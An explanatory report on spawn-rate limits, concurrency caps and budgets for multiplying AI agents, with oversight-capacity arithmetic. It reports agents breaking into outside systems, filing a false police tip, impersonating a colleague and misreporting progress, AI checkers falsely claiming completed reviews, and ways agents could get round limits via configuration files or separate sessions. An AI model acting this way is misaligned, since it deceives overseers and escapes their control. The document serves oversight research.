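# Limits on how fast AI agents can multiply, as a means of human oversight

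## How agents start other agents, and why people propose to limit it

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model works through a task in many steps. The model plans, acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line, reads the results, and plans again. Agents can also start other agents. A coding agent with a large job may hand parts of it to a dozen others within seconds, and each of those may divide its part again. The people responsible for the work may take hours or weeks to notice that something has gone wrong, understand it and stop it. Some researchers and commentators therefore propose limiting how fast agents can start others, how many can run at once, or how many one task can start in total. They hope these limits will keep a deployment within what people can oversee. There is little direct evidence that they would, and most of the case rests on reasoning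 about how the software and its human reviewers behave.

### From one request to sixteen agents

A language model by itself only produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, explains that to act, a model needs a harness, the software around it that turns its outputs into actions and feeds the results back. A model "starts an agent" by outputting a request, which the harness carries out, delays or refuses. Most proposals for limiting agent numbers rely on this step.

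An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own task and its own working context (the text the model is currently processing). One design can run as thousands of instances. An agent that starts others and assigns their work is an orchestrator, and the agents it starts are its subagents.

The following example combines two patterns from Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the documentation for the programming tool Claude Code. A developer asks the agent to check a program for security flaws before release. The main session, the orchestrator, starts three subagents, one each to review the login code, the database and the interface to other programs. For each subagent, the model writes a short task description, and the harness opens a new instance that receives this description but not the conversation so far. The reviewers work in parallel and together find twelve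 possible flaws. Each reviewer then starts one verifier for every flaw it found, to test whether the flaw is real. The verifiers return results to the reviewers, the reviewers return summaries to the orchestrator, and the orchestrator gives the developer one answer. The orchestrator, three reviewers and twelve verifiers make sixteen instances in total.

The number sixteen came from how many flaws the reviewers found, not from a person's decision. A faulty reviewer that listed four hundred flaws would have requested four hundred verifiers. The developer may not notice the difference, because a terminal session returns only the top-level summary, though they can see the subagents as a tree in a panel. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, the agent also passes work to a custom subagent without human instruction whenever a task matches that subagent's description.

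Claude Code subagents only recently gained the ability to start their own subagents. JessYT, in *Claude Code Subagents Can Now Spawn Their Own Subagents*, dates the feature to a release of June 10, 2026. Before then, the main session had to assign all the work. Agents are increasingly organizing such work themselves. Mollick (2026), in *The Dot and the Swarm*, had expected that people would have to design teams of agents much as they design companies, but now thinks AI can also learn to organize work.

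### Three ways the numbers grow

People can launch many instances of an agent, and agents can start subagents, as in the security review. A system could also, in principle, copy itself to machines that nobody assigned to it.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem shows the scale that deliberate launching has reached. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about ninety years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without bound in finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that it can. The group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and it finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Nearly 100 agents had already spent some 50 hours settling a related question about fluids without viscosity.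 Staff gave different groups different versions of the problem, moved agents over from other problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising, and used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect each group's best ideas and share them with the others. Staff thus steered groups of agents rather than individual ones. OpenAI does not break down how many agents were started directly by staff and how many by other agents.

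The agents on this one problem sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (word fragments) of output. They averaged eight or nine messages a second over 88 hours. Someone who spent ten seconds on each message would need 7,500 hours, or around four working years, to read them all. Cost limits such runs to some degree. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an estimate of several million dollars from Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) puts the tokens for OpenAI's whole effort, including the other problems it tried, at $15 million at the public price of the company's GPT-6 Astra model. A large company can pay that, and a run of a few hundred agents costs far less.

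Subagents come in smaller numbers but are used in everyday work. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues consulted firms including online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and startups, and found that few were deliberately building systems of connected agents. Coding was the exception, because commercial coding tools already start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. Anthropic says Claude Code also has teams, in which one session assigns tasks to others and the members message each other directly. The open-source agent OpenClaw lets subagents start their own subagents, and its developers cap the number of active children per agent to prevent "runaway fan-out". Fan-out is the number of subagents one agent starts, and its effect compounds with each level. If an agent starts five subagents, each of those starts five, and each of those starts five more, 155 instances are running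 below the first.

Reid and colleagues list self-replicating agent populations among the worries of AI safety research, but the commercial deployments they describe include none. In ordinary deployments, people launch agents and agents start subagents. Every new instance passes through software that somebody operates and computing that somebody pays for, so it can be refused there. A system that had copied its model to a stranger's computer, however, would run under a different harness, and a limit in the original harness would not apply to it. Preventing theft of the model and getting the computer's owner to act would matter much more than such a limit.

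### The limits, and the time they are meant to buy

Four kinds of limit act on the number of instances, and the security review shows how differently they work.

A spawn rate limit caps how many new agent instances can start per unit of time. At two starts a minute, the review's fifteen subagents take about seven minutes to start instead of a few seconds. The faulty reviewer with four hundred findings would need more than three hours to start all its verifiers, which gives somebody a chance to notice the growing queue.

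A concurrency cap limits how many instances can run at once. With a cap of six subagents, the three reviewers leave room for three verifiers, and the other nine wait. The cap does not limit the total number of instances started. If each verifier finishes in a minute, three places allow 180 verifiers an hour, and the faulty reviewer gets through its whole list in a little over two hours.

A total budget is the maximum number of instances that a task or account may ever start. With a budget of ten subagents, the review gets three reviewers and seven verifiers, and the reviewers have to test the remaining five findings themselves or leave them untested. The budget stops the faulty reviewer even if nobody is watching, but it also stops a sound review of a large program.

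Nesting depth is the number of generations of subagents that the harness permits below the first agent. At a depth of one, an orchestrator can start reviewers, but the reviewers cannot start verifiers. The orchestrator could still start a thousand reviewers, so a depth limit does little to limit the total number of agents unless something else restricts fan-out.

Products combine these limits. Claude Code, for instance, comes with a depth limit and a concurrency cap but no limit on the total number of agents in a session. Outside the harness, cloud and model providers can also set compute quotas, which limit the tokens, requests or processors an account may use.

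Whether any such number is low enough depends on how long people take to react. The oversight cycle time is the time from the start of a fault until people have noticed it, understood it, decided what to do and stopped it. Exposure is the number of agent instances that can start within one such cycle. If a cycle takes two hours and a faulty orchestrator starts one subagent a second, the exposure is 7,200. A limit of one start a minute reduces it to 120 without requiring people to react faster.

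People can notice a fault well before they manage to stop it. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people while helping to organize an event. Another agent created an empty file with a matching name, and the agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Each agent had spent more than eight hours on the search by the time a person stepped in and ended it. The damage stayed small because it was confined to the work of four agents. A system that started one new instance a minute would have added 5,760 instances over those four days, all of which could have been exposed to the error.

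Subagents make a system harder to stop, because someone may shut down an orchestrator while its subagents keep running unseen. In some configurations of Claude Code, a background subagent can outlast the subagent that started it and deliver its result to the main conversation afterwards. The cycle ends only when the last affected instance has stopped, so if shutting down an agent does not also stop the agents below it, the cycle is longer than the system's operators probably assume.

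### The case for a limit, and two doubts

The main argument for a limit is that if instances multiply faster than people can notice and stop a fault, the people formally in charge cannot act before the damage is done. Limiting new instances slows the growth until they have time to act. Much of this reasoning comes from Reid and colleagues. A failure can spread through a group of agents at machine speed, and because many instances run from a single design, one flaw can appear identically in all of them. Reviewers under a heavy load also begin to approve requests by reflex, and this can go on for a long time before any visible failure.

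Their recommendations are more cautious than the argument might suggest. They advise organizations to set a maximum sustainable load per reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, to slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. They recommend caps on concurrent subagents only to contain those that keep running after their orchestrator has stopped, and they don't measure how well the caps work.

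The idea of building in time for people to act predates the current products. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, suggested that agents should periodically "time out" until a human reviews and reauthorizes them, and that the original user should be able to shut down every subagent an agent has started. It also raised the idea of automatic shutdowns when a warning sign crosses a threshold, such as a rush of new jobs from unknown accounts, and compared these to the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock markets. It did not propose a limit on the number of agents.

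Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, wants large swarms of agents outlawed. Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, holds that people can keep track of a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten", and cites the OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The figure of ten is a judgment that isn't based on any measurement. A limit of ten would have ruled out both the 10,000 agents used on Navier–Stokes and the hundred or so used on the easier problem.

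All such proposals limit the number of instances, which may be the wrong quantity to limit. Claude Code's built-in search subagents can read files but not change them, and fifty of those plausibly need less watching than a single agent that can send payments. The amount of material to review also depends on how much each agent writes. The Navier–Stokes agents produced about 13 million tokens each on average, and a tenth as many agents writing ten times as much would have produced the same total. People could trust the result without reading all that text because Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, verified the proof. Lean did not check the agents' conduct, for which OpenAI relied on monitoring and isolation. The objection to counting instances seems strongest when a limit is meant to match reviewers' workload. It is weaker when the limit is meant to contain a runaway fault, where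 each new instance repeats the same mistake and having fewer instances reduces the damage. Counting is also practical because the harness has to handle every start anyway, whereas it cannot easily determine how dangerous a task is.

The other doubt is that people or agents can get around limits. A Claude Code user can raise the concurrency cap to any whole number by changing a setting, and the cap does not cover agents run by some of the tool's other features. Shavit and colleagues warned that a system could get around a hard-coded restriction by having another party carry out the forbidden action, for instance by emailing a person and persuading them to do it. Similarly, an agent that the harness has refused a subagent might run a script that opens a separate session, or give each permitted instance more work. How much this weakens a limit depends largely on where the limit is kept. An agent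 with access to its own configuration files may be able to change a setting stored there, while a quota on the provider's servers is much harder for it to reach.

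## Measuring how much agent activity people can oversee

Anyone setting a limit on agent numbers needs to measure the human overseers' oversight cycle time and review capacity. Review capacity is the reviewer time available in a given period for review at the required depth. It determines how much work people can check when nothing has gone wrong. A team may do well on only one of these measures. For example, an engineer on call might be able to shut down every agent within a minute, yet have time to read only a fraction of what those agents produce.

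### Timing the cycle

Timing the four stages of the oversight cycle requires five timestamps. The first is when the fault begins, which somebody usually has to reconstruct from the logs. Noticing ends when a person first sees a sign of trouble, so an unread alert does not count. Understanding ends when that person knows what went wrong and which instances it affects. Deciding ends when someone with the authority orders a response. Stopping ends when the last affected instance, including any subagent that outlives its orchestrator, is no longer running.

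An operator can time the last two stages in drills. To time stopping, they can start a harmless tree of subagents, order a shutdown and check when the last one ends. A drill to time deciding is probably more useful on a Sunday night than during office hours, because much of that stage may be spent reaching someone with authority. Noticing is harder to test, since people who know about a drill are already watching. Planting a fault without telling the reviewers is a more realistic test.

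One real incident suggests that noticing can take months. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model had been assigned to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates that notice to October 7, 81 days after the tip. Because Anthropic discovered the tip and decided to contact the police within those 81 days, they are an upper bound on how long noticing took. The harm was slight because the website's records listed the tip as spam and nobody had forwarded it to the police.

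A second case went unnoticed for longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents and disclosed them in July. In August, staff gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, came across transcripts that the search had missed. These revealed the fourth incident, which had happened in January, six to eight months earlier.

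Average detection times come out too short because they leave out faults that nobody has discovered yet. An average of Anthropic's detection times taken in July, for example, would have missed the January incident, which was still undiscovered. An operator planning for the worst would do better to use the slowest known detection times and allow for slower ones.

Delays this long also change which limit is useful. At one new instance a minute, 116,640 instances could start in 81 days. A spawn rate limit gives people useful time to respond when they notice faults within hours, but when a fault goes unnoticed for months, only a total budget firmly caps the number of instances.

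Part of the delay comes from how errors develop during a run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The typical fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between a fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. In one case, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where a file was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. An operator who watches only for crashes or wrong final answers would notice such a fault near the end of the run, when many other agents may already have built on it.

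In 72% of the failed runs, the logs contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. One Claude instance annotated each run, so these percentages depend on a model's reading of the logs. They still suggest that better monitoring could considerably shorten the time it takes to notice an error.

People watching an agent live can miss what it does. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents operating a computer screen on pages designed to manipulate users. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly, even though each was supervising only one agent. Participants also often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. Operators can shorten the cycle in the same way, by stopping an agent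 before investigating, but they will interrupt some sound work.

### From reviewer hours to agent runs

Review capacity is easier to calculate. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, studies institutions such as patent offices and courts, where AI makes it cheap to submit more material for people to review. The central condition is

$$V \times L \le C$$

where $V$ is the number of items that need review in a period, $L$ is the reviewer time each item needs at the required depth, and $C$ is the reviewer time available.

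Suppose a company has two reviewers who each have six hours a day to review agent runs, where a run is one agent instance's work from start to result. Together they have 720 minutes, so if a review takes six minutes, they can review 120 runs a day. If the company's agents complete 240 runs a day, either half go unreviewed or each gets three minutes. Naito cites evidence from patent offices that when a promotion reduces the hours an examiner has for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

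The six minutes have to cover more than reading. Naito divides the time per item into triage (working out what kind of statement a passage is and which standard applies to it), judgment (checking it against that standard) and response (acting on the verdict). Response is easy to leave out of the estimate, but if one run in twenty needs half an hour of follow-up, the average rises to seven and a half minutes and the two reviewers can handle only 96 runs a day.

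Some oversight also happens before a run starts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents at work. These developers set restrictions in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. The company's six hours should therefore exclude the time reviewers spend on the first three tasks, and a company that counts all working hours will overestimate its capacity.

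### What people catch in six minutes

The six-minute figure is an assumption, and a laboratory study gives some reason to doubt it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six Python programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, made a mistake that caused the automatic checks to fail in two, and made a mistake that the checks did not catch in the other two. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functionality.

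Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent mistakes, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they failed to resolve, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Repairing a mistake also takes time, so the difference does not prove that longer reviews catch more mistakes.

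Six minutes is still close to the time participants spent when they missed the mistake. If a sound review takes 10.8 minutes, the company's two reviewers can handle 66 runs a day instead of 120. The figure of 66 is only illustrative, because the study timed whole tasks, including instructing the agent, and each task involved a single function. Reviewing a long agent run could easily take longer.

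The value of an hour of review also depends on the reviewer's programming skill. Beginners resolved 17% of silent mistakes, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. An organization that doubles its review hours by assigning less skilled people may gain much less than double the oversight.

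Experienced developers have habits that leave them open to the same kind of mistake. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and that some treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews couldn't measure how many faults the developers missed. But a silent mistake by definition passes the tests, so a reviewer who relies on tests will approve it no matter how much time the reviewer has.

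One failure that Reid and colleagues examine is oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene. To prevent it, an organization needs a way to tell when its reviewers are close to saturation, and asking how confident they feel is a poor one. In the laboratory study, participants were about as confident when they missed a mistake as when they caught it. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish the two cases, and eye movements gave no reliable signal. Time on task and the share of time without typing both differed. The share without typing was 62% when participants caught the mistake and 43% when they missed it, and they may well have been reading and thinking during those pauses. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were also somewhat informative, but mainly when compared with each person's usual ratings.

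A drop in review time per run is an easily measured sign that reviewers may be overloaded, though they may also speed up because the runs have become simpler. Planting faults in the runs and counting how many reviewers find is a more direct test. If they find most of the faults at 60 runs a day and far fewer at 100, the limit on what they can reliably review is somewhere between the two. The planted faults should include some that produce no visible error, because a test using only obvious failures would overstate how well reviewers catch problems.

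Visible failures may also make people work more carefully for a short time afterwards. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 12 of 24 silent mistakes that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but if the effect is real, one visible failure does little to keep people vigilant over a whole working day.

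### Simulated fatigue

The 120 runs rest on the assumption that a reviewer is as good at the end of the day as at the beginning. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated what happens if that is false. The test set contains 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, with a deliberately high share of hard cases. Turan labeled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. An automatic guard gives each action a risk score, lets low-scoring actions proceed and sends the rest to a reviewer.

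The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and then tires:

$$r(n) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, n - K)\bigr)$$

Here $r(n)$ is the probability of catching a dangerous action at the $n$th review, and $K$ is the number of reviews before fatigue sets in. If $K$ is 25, the reviewer is certain to catch a dangerous action up to the 25th review, but has a 60% chance of catching one at the 45th and a 20% chance from the 65th onward. Turan varied the guard's threshold to find what share of actions the reviewer should see.

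| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Share of actions reviewed at the safest setting | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, reviewing everything lets through more danger than reviewing a selection. That result follows from the formula. Turan did not measure any human reviewers and says that the shape of the fatigue curve is an assumption. Real people also make mistakes when fresh and may recover after a break, which the formula doesn't allow for.

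The results give less support to a strict cap on reviews than the title might suggest. At the safest setting in the first row, the reviewer sees 80 of the 125 actions, although fatigue sets in after ten. In this model, even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, so reviewing an action is still better than letting it through unseen. The gain comes from keeping routine actions away from the reviewer. A limit on agent numbers is less selective because it holds back both routine and dangerous work.

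Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions give the attacker a 40% chance of getting the malicious one approved. When the guard sends 26%, the attacker needs about 100 before the chance rises above zero. A runaway orchestrator could tire reviewers in the same way without an attacker, and a spawn limit might protect their attention in that case.

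It is also hard to decide which actions count as dangerous. A language model labeled the same 125 actions three times, each time under instructions to play a different reviewer. Agreement among the three sets of labels was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the "cautious" one called only 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these personas did.

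### When the load keeps growing

A capacity that is sufficient today may not be next year. Naito's Proposition 1 concerns a workload that grows by a constant percentage each year while capacity grows by a constant amount, as it does when an organization hires the same number of reviewers every year. However much spare capacity there is at the start, the workload eventually exceeds it. The crossing comes at the time $t$ when

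$$(1+g)^t = s(1+at)$$

where $g$ is the annual growth rate of the workload, $s$ is the initial capacity divided by the initial workload, and $a$ is the yearly addition to capacity as a fraction of the initial capacity. The left side compounds and the right side rises in a straight line, so the left side must overtake it.

If capacity is otherwise constant, doubling it delays the crossing by $\ln 2 / \ln(1+g)$ years, or 2.6 years at 30% growth. At that rate, even a permanent 95% cut in the workload delays it by only 11.4 years. Slowing growth has a larger effect, since halving the rate from 30% to 15% nearly doubles the time that remains. Naito concludes that hiring and better tools only postpone the problem, whereas a cap on what enters review changes how the workload grows.

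How soon this matters depends heavily on the growth rate. Suppose the company starts with 60 runs a day, half its capacity, and adds one reviewer each year. If runs double every year, the workload reaches capacity after two years, or after one year without the hiring. If runs grow by 30% a year, hiring keeps up for about nine years. The proposition holds in both cases, but most managers would worry only about the first.

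Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, and the 30% is not based on data from agent deployments. The argument also applies more narrowly than its algebra suggests, only where errors can cause severe harm, no mechanical check can establish correctness, a person or organization is accountable, and anyone can submit material. A company running its own agents usually doesn't meet the last condition, because it can decide how much work to give them. Many companies do keep close control of their agents. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. A company loses some of that control when agents decide how many other agents to start. Their numbers can then multiply within minutes, much faster than the company can hire people to oversee them.

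### Expanding oversight instead

The main alternative to limiting agents is to scale up oversight. Reviewers could approve similar actions in batches, and AI systems could read every run and pass only the suspicious ones to people. If the AI systems flagged 2% of runs, the company's 120 daily reviews would cover 6,000 runs a day. On this view, a cap of 120 gives up much useful work to keep an outdated method of review.

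Batch review works best when a fault is common. Instances built from one design tend to share its flaws, so a small sample can reveal them. If a flaw affects one run in ten, a reviewer who checks 20 randomly chosen runs has an 88% chance of seeing at least one affected run. If it affects one run in a thousand, the chance is 2%. Batch review is therefore useful for faults that multiply with the number of agents, but it is unlikely to catch a rare, serious one such as the January break-in.

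Anthropic's search for further break-ins shows that AI can help review far more agent activity than people could alone. After finding the fourth incident, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. At the running example's pace, two people would have needed about 300 years to review those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. That is encouraging, but finding four known incidents doesn't show how many unknown ones a search misses. The earlier search, which also relied on an AI agent, missed the January incident because it never reached the relevant transcripts.

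Naito replies that an AI system that checks other AI systems can also make mistakes, so somebody has to check it too. A person who approves work because an unverified checker passed it has certified something that nobody reviewed. Naito also argues that AI assistance raises reviewers' throughput by a bounded factor, so, like hiring, it only delays the problem.

The first reply is right about accountability, but if its argument ruled out AI checkers, it would also rule out human reviewers, who are fallible too. Those in the laboratory missed most silent mistakes. The important measure is how many faults each arrangement misses, which an organization can estimate by planting faults for both people and AI checkers to find.

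The claim about a bounded factor is the weaker of the two. Naito's mathematics shows that if capacity also grows at a compound rate, the workload overtakes it only if the workload grows faster. AI checkers run on the same kind of computing as the agents they check, so their capacity could plausibly grow about as fast. Human attention could not, so it still limits how much work the checkers can pass on for review. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. With 120 reviews a day, people could oversee about 306 runs of the first system or 405 of the second. Both figures are well above 120 but far below the 6,000 runs possible if only 2% needed human review. Reliability of 76% would also be too low for most consequential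 work.

Adding more AI checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults when tested alone. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1%. If the second misses 80% of the faults the first missed, perhaps because both read the same misleading log, together they miss 8%. AI checkers can also skip work without reporting it. In 68% of runs in one experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review. In most of those runs, they claimed the review was complete or did not disclose that they had skipped files.

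The case for AI assistance is strongest for noticing problems, which takes people weeks or months even though the logs often contain the evidence. The case for using it to justify removing limits on the number of agents is weaker, at least until an operator knows what its AI checkers miss. The company in the example could raise its limit above 120 in steps, adding runs only while its reviewers and AI checkers together still find the faults it plants.

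## Working out the limit

The company in the example can review 120 runs a day. To turn that capacity into a harness setting, it also has to know how many instances a fault could start before anyone stops it. That number depends on the oversight cycle time and the kind of limit. Most of the calculation is simple arithmetic, but the inputs are estimates.

### Growth without a limit

Suppose each agent instance starts another every ten minutes and none of them stop. The population then doubles every ten minutes. After a time $T$, a single instance has become

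$$N(T) = 2^{T/d}$$

instances, where $d$ is the doubling time. A four-hour oversight cycle contains 24 doublings, so by the time people stop the fault there are $2^{24}$ instances, or about 16.8 million. If they stop it in two hours, there are 4,096. Most companies would run out of money or computing power well before the larger number. But every ten minutes of delay still doubles the problem, so people who respond a little faster gain very little.

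### Starts per hour

The usual way to enforce a rate while allowing short bursts is an algorithm called the token bucket. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a networking textbook, explains it for data packets, and Anthropic applies it to requests for its models, according to the company's *Rate limits*. In a version for agents, the bucket holds up to $B$ permits. (The textbook calls them tokens, but they are unrelated to the word fragments that models produce.) The harness adds permits at a steady rate $r$ and discards any that do not fit. Each new instance uses one permit. When the bucket is empty, the harness either holds a request for a new instance until the next permit arrives or refuses it.

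The bucket contains at most $B$ permits when a fault begins, and it gains at most $rT$ more during an oversight cycle of length $T$. Since every start uses one permit,

$$\text{exposure} \le B + rT$$

The company's 120 reviewable runs, spread over an eight-hour day, allow 15 starts an hour, or one every four minutes. Suppose it also allows a burst of 10. An orchestrator that requests 30 subagents gets 10 immediately and the other 20 at four-minute intervals, the last after 80 minutes. With a four-hour cycle, up to $10 + 15 \times 4 = 70$ instances can start before anyone can act.

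| Oversight cycle | Instances with no limit, doubling every ten minutes | Exposure at 15 starts an hour, day and night | Exposure if permits arrive only in working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Four hours | 16.8 million | 70 | 70 |
| Two days | A number with 87 digits | 730 | 250 |

With a ten-minute cycle, nearly all the exposure comes from the burst, so cutting the burst from 10 to 3 would reduce the exposure from 12 to 5, while cutting the hourly rate would hardly help. With a two-day cycle, almost all of it comes from the hourly rate.

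The last column matters because the company calculated its rate from an eight-hour day. If the bucket keeps filling overnight, agents can start 360 runs a day, three times as many as the reviewers can check. Even if the company adds permits only during working hours, a day that begins with a full bucket allows 130 starts. The company could accept that its reviewers sometimes fall ten runs behind, or it could lower the rate to 13.75 an hour, which returns the daily maximum to 120.

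Review capacity may not be the tighter constraint. Suppose the company decides that it could cope with at most 50 faulty instances. The rate must then also satisfy

$$r \le \frac{50 - B}{T}$$

With a burst of 10 and a four-hour cycle, this gives ten starts an hour, so the slow response keeps the company below the 15 an hour that its reviewers could handle. With a ten-minute cycle it gives 240 an hour, and reviewer capacity is again the limit. The two limits are equal at a cycle of two hours and forty minutes. A company with a longer cycle gains nothing by hiring more reviewers until it can stop faults faster. With a two-day cycle, it could allow less than one start an hour, and most of its reviewers' time would go unused. The figure of 50 is a judgment about how much damage the company can accept, and no published measurement provides it.

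Rate limits that providers set for other reasons can be far too high for human oversight. Anthropic allows each organization 300 requests a minute to create agents, sessions and environments for the agents it hosts. If every request started an instance, 72,000 could start in a four-hour cycle. Anthropic says its limits are meant to manage capacity, prevent abuse and avoid accidental overspending, and 300 a minute may well be reasonable for those aims.

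The formula also requires one bucket to cover every agent below a task, or every agent in an account. According to the textbook chapter, $N$ senders with separate buckets can together send at $N$ times the rate, with $N$ times the burst. With agents, $N$ grows, because each new instance brings a new bucket. The population that reached 16.8 million in four hours grew under a seemingly strict limit of one start every ten minutes per agent.

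### Agents running at once

The effect of a concurrency cap depends on how long each instance runs. Operations researchers use a result called Little's law, which Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, explains and proves again for finite periods. Applied to agents, it is

$$\bar{N} = \lambda W$$

where $\bar{N}$ is the average number of instances running, $\lambda$ is the average number of starts per hour and $W$ is the average lifetime in hours. The proof takes a few lines. If 120 runs last 20 minutes each, they add up to 40 hours of running time. Dividing the 40 hours by the eight-hour day gives an average of five instances running. Dividing them by the 120 runs gives the average lifetime. Both averages come from the same total, so the start rate links them. The order in which the harness serves requests makes no difference, and starts may be frequent in the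 morning and rare in the afternoon.

Conversely, a cap of $K$ instances allows up to $K/W$ starts an hour. A cap of five with 20-minute runs allows 15, the same as the company's rate limit. The cap and the rate limit stop being equivalent when a fault changes how long instances last. If each instance crashes after ten seconds and the orchestrator immediately replaces it, a cap of five allows 1,800 starts an hour, or 7,200 in a four-hour cycle. If instances hang and never finish, the cap blocks every start after the fifth, whereas the rate limit alone would let up to 70 run at once. A company that wants protection against both faults needs both limits.

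Little's law also gives an average, not a peak, and Little points out that it measures what has happened and does not forecast. A team that hands out most of its work at nine in the morning might have 15 agents running then and two after lunch. A cap of five, the day's average, would delay the morning's work every day. The cap therefore has to be some way above the average, which also allows a fault to create more agents before reaching the cap.

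### Generations and totals

A depth limit bounds the size of one tree of agents, provided that something else bounds the fan-out. If every agent starts $f$ subagents and there are $g$ generations below the first agent, the tree contains

$$1 + f + f^2 + \dots + f^g = \frac{f^{g+1}-1}{f-1}$$

instances. With a fan-out of 4 and five generations, that is 1,365. At six minutes each, the company's two reviewers would need more than eleven working days to check them. Allowing one generation fewer reduces the tree to 341, and reducing the fan-out to 3 has almost the same effect, with 364.

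This formula does not include time. A tree of 1,365 agents can grow in a minute if nothing limits the rate, and a person or a scheduled job can start another tree immediately afterwards. The formula also assumes that $f$ is the total number of subagents an agent starts. If a harness limits only how many subagents an agent has at once, the agent can keep replacing the ones that finish, and the depth limit no longer bounds the total.

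*EffGen* (2026) presents a framework for running small language models as agents. The framework splits a task into subtasks, then starts one subagent for each unless the agent is already at the maximum depth, in which case the agent does the task itself. This kind of depth limit leaves the amount of work unchanged but gives more of it to each instance, so it can reduce the number of instances without reducing what people have to review.

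A total budget gives the simplest bound. A budget of $M$ instances keeps the exposure at or below $M$, however long the cycle lasts, as long as nobody renews the budget in the meantime. A budget of 120 that resets every morning is equivalent to a rate limit of 120 a day with a burst of 120, and would allow 9,720 starts over an 81-day delay.

### Approval as a limit

Many harnesses do not count agents but ask for approval each time an agent wants to start another. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, calculates when such approval can contain a growing population. In the model, each agent makes $b$ attempts to start another agent, and the harness approves each attempt independently with probability $p$. An agent therefore starts

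$$m = bp$$

others on average. This is a branching process, a type of model that mathematicians developed in the nineteenth century to study how family names die out. If $m$ is 1 or less, the population is certain to die out eventually. If $m$ is greater than 1, it has some chance of growing forever. The threshold is $p = 1/b$, so for agents that make eight attempts each, the harness has to approve no more than one request in eight.

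The chance of dying out, $q$, follows from a short argument. For an agent's descendants to die out, each of its $b$ attempts must either fail, which has probability $1-p$, or produce an agent whose own descendants die out, which has probability $pq$. So

$$q = (1 - p + pq)^b$$

and $q$ is the smallest solution between 0 and 1. For $b = 2$ and $p$ above one half, it is $((1-p)/p)^2$. At an approval rate of 55%, this gives a 67% chance of dying out and a 33% chance of escape.

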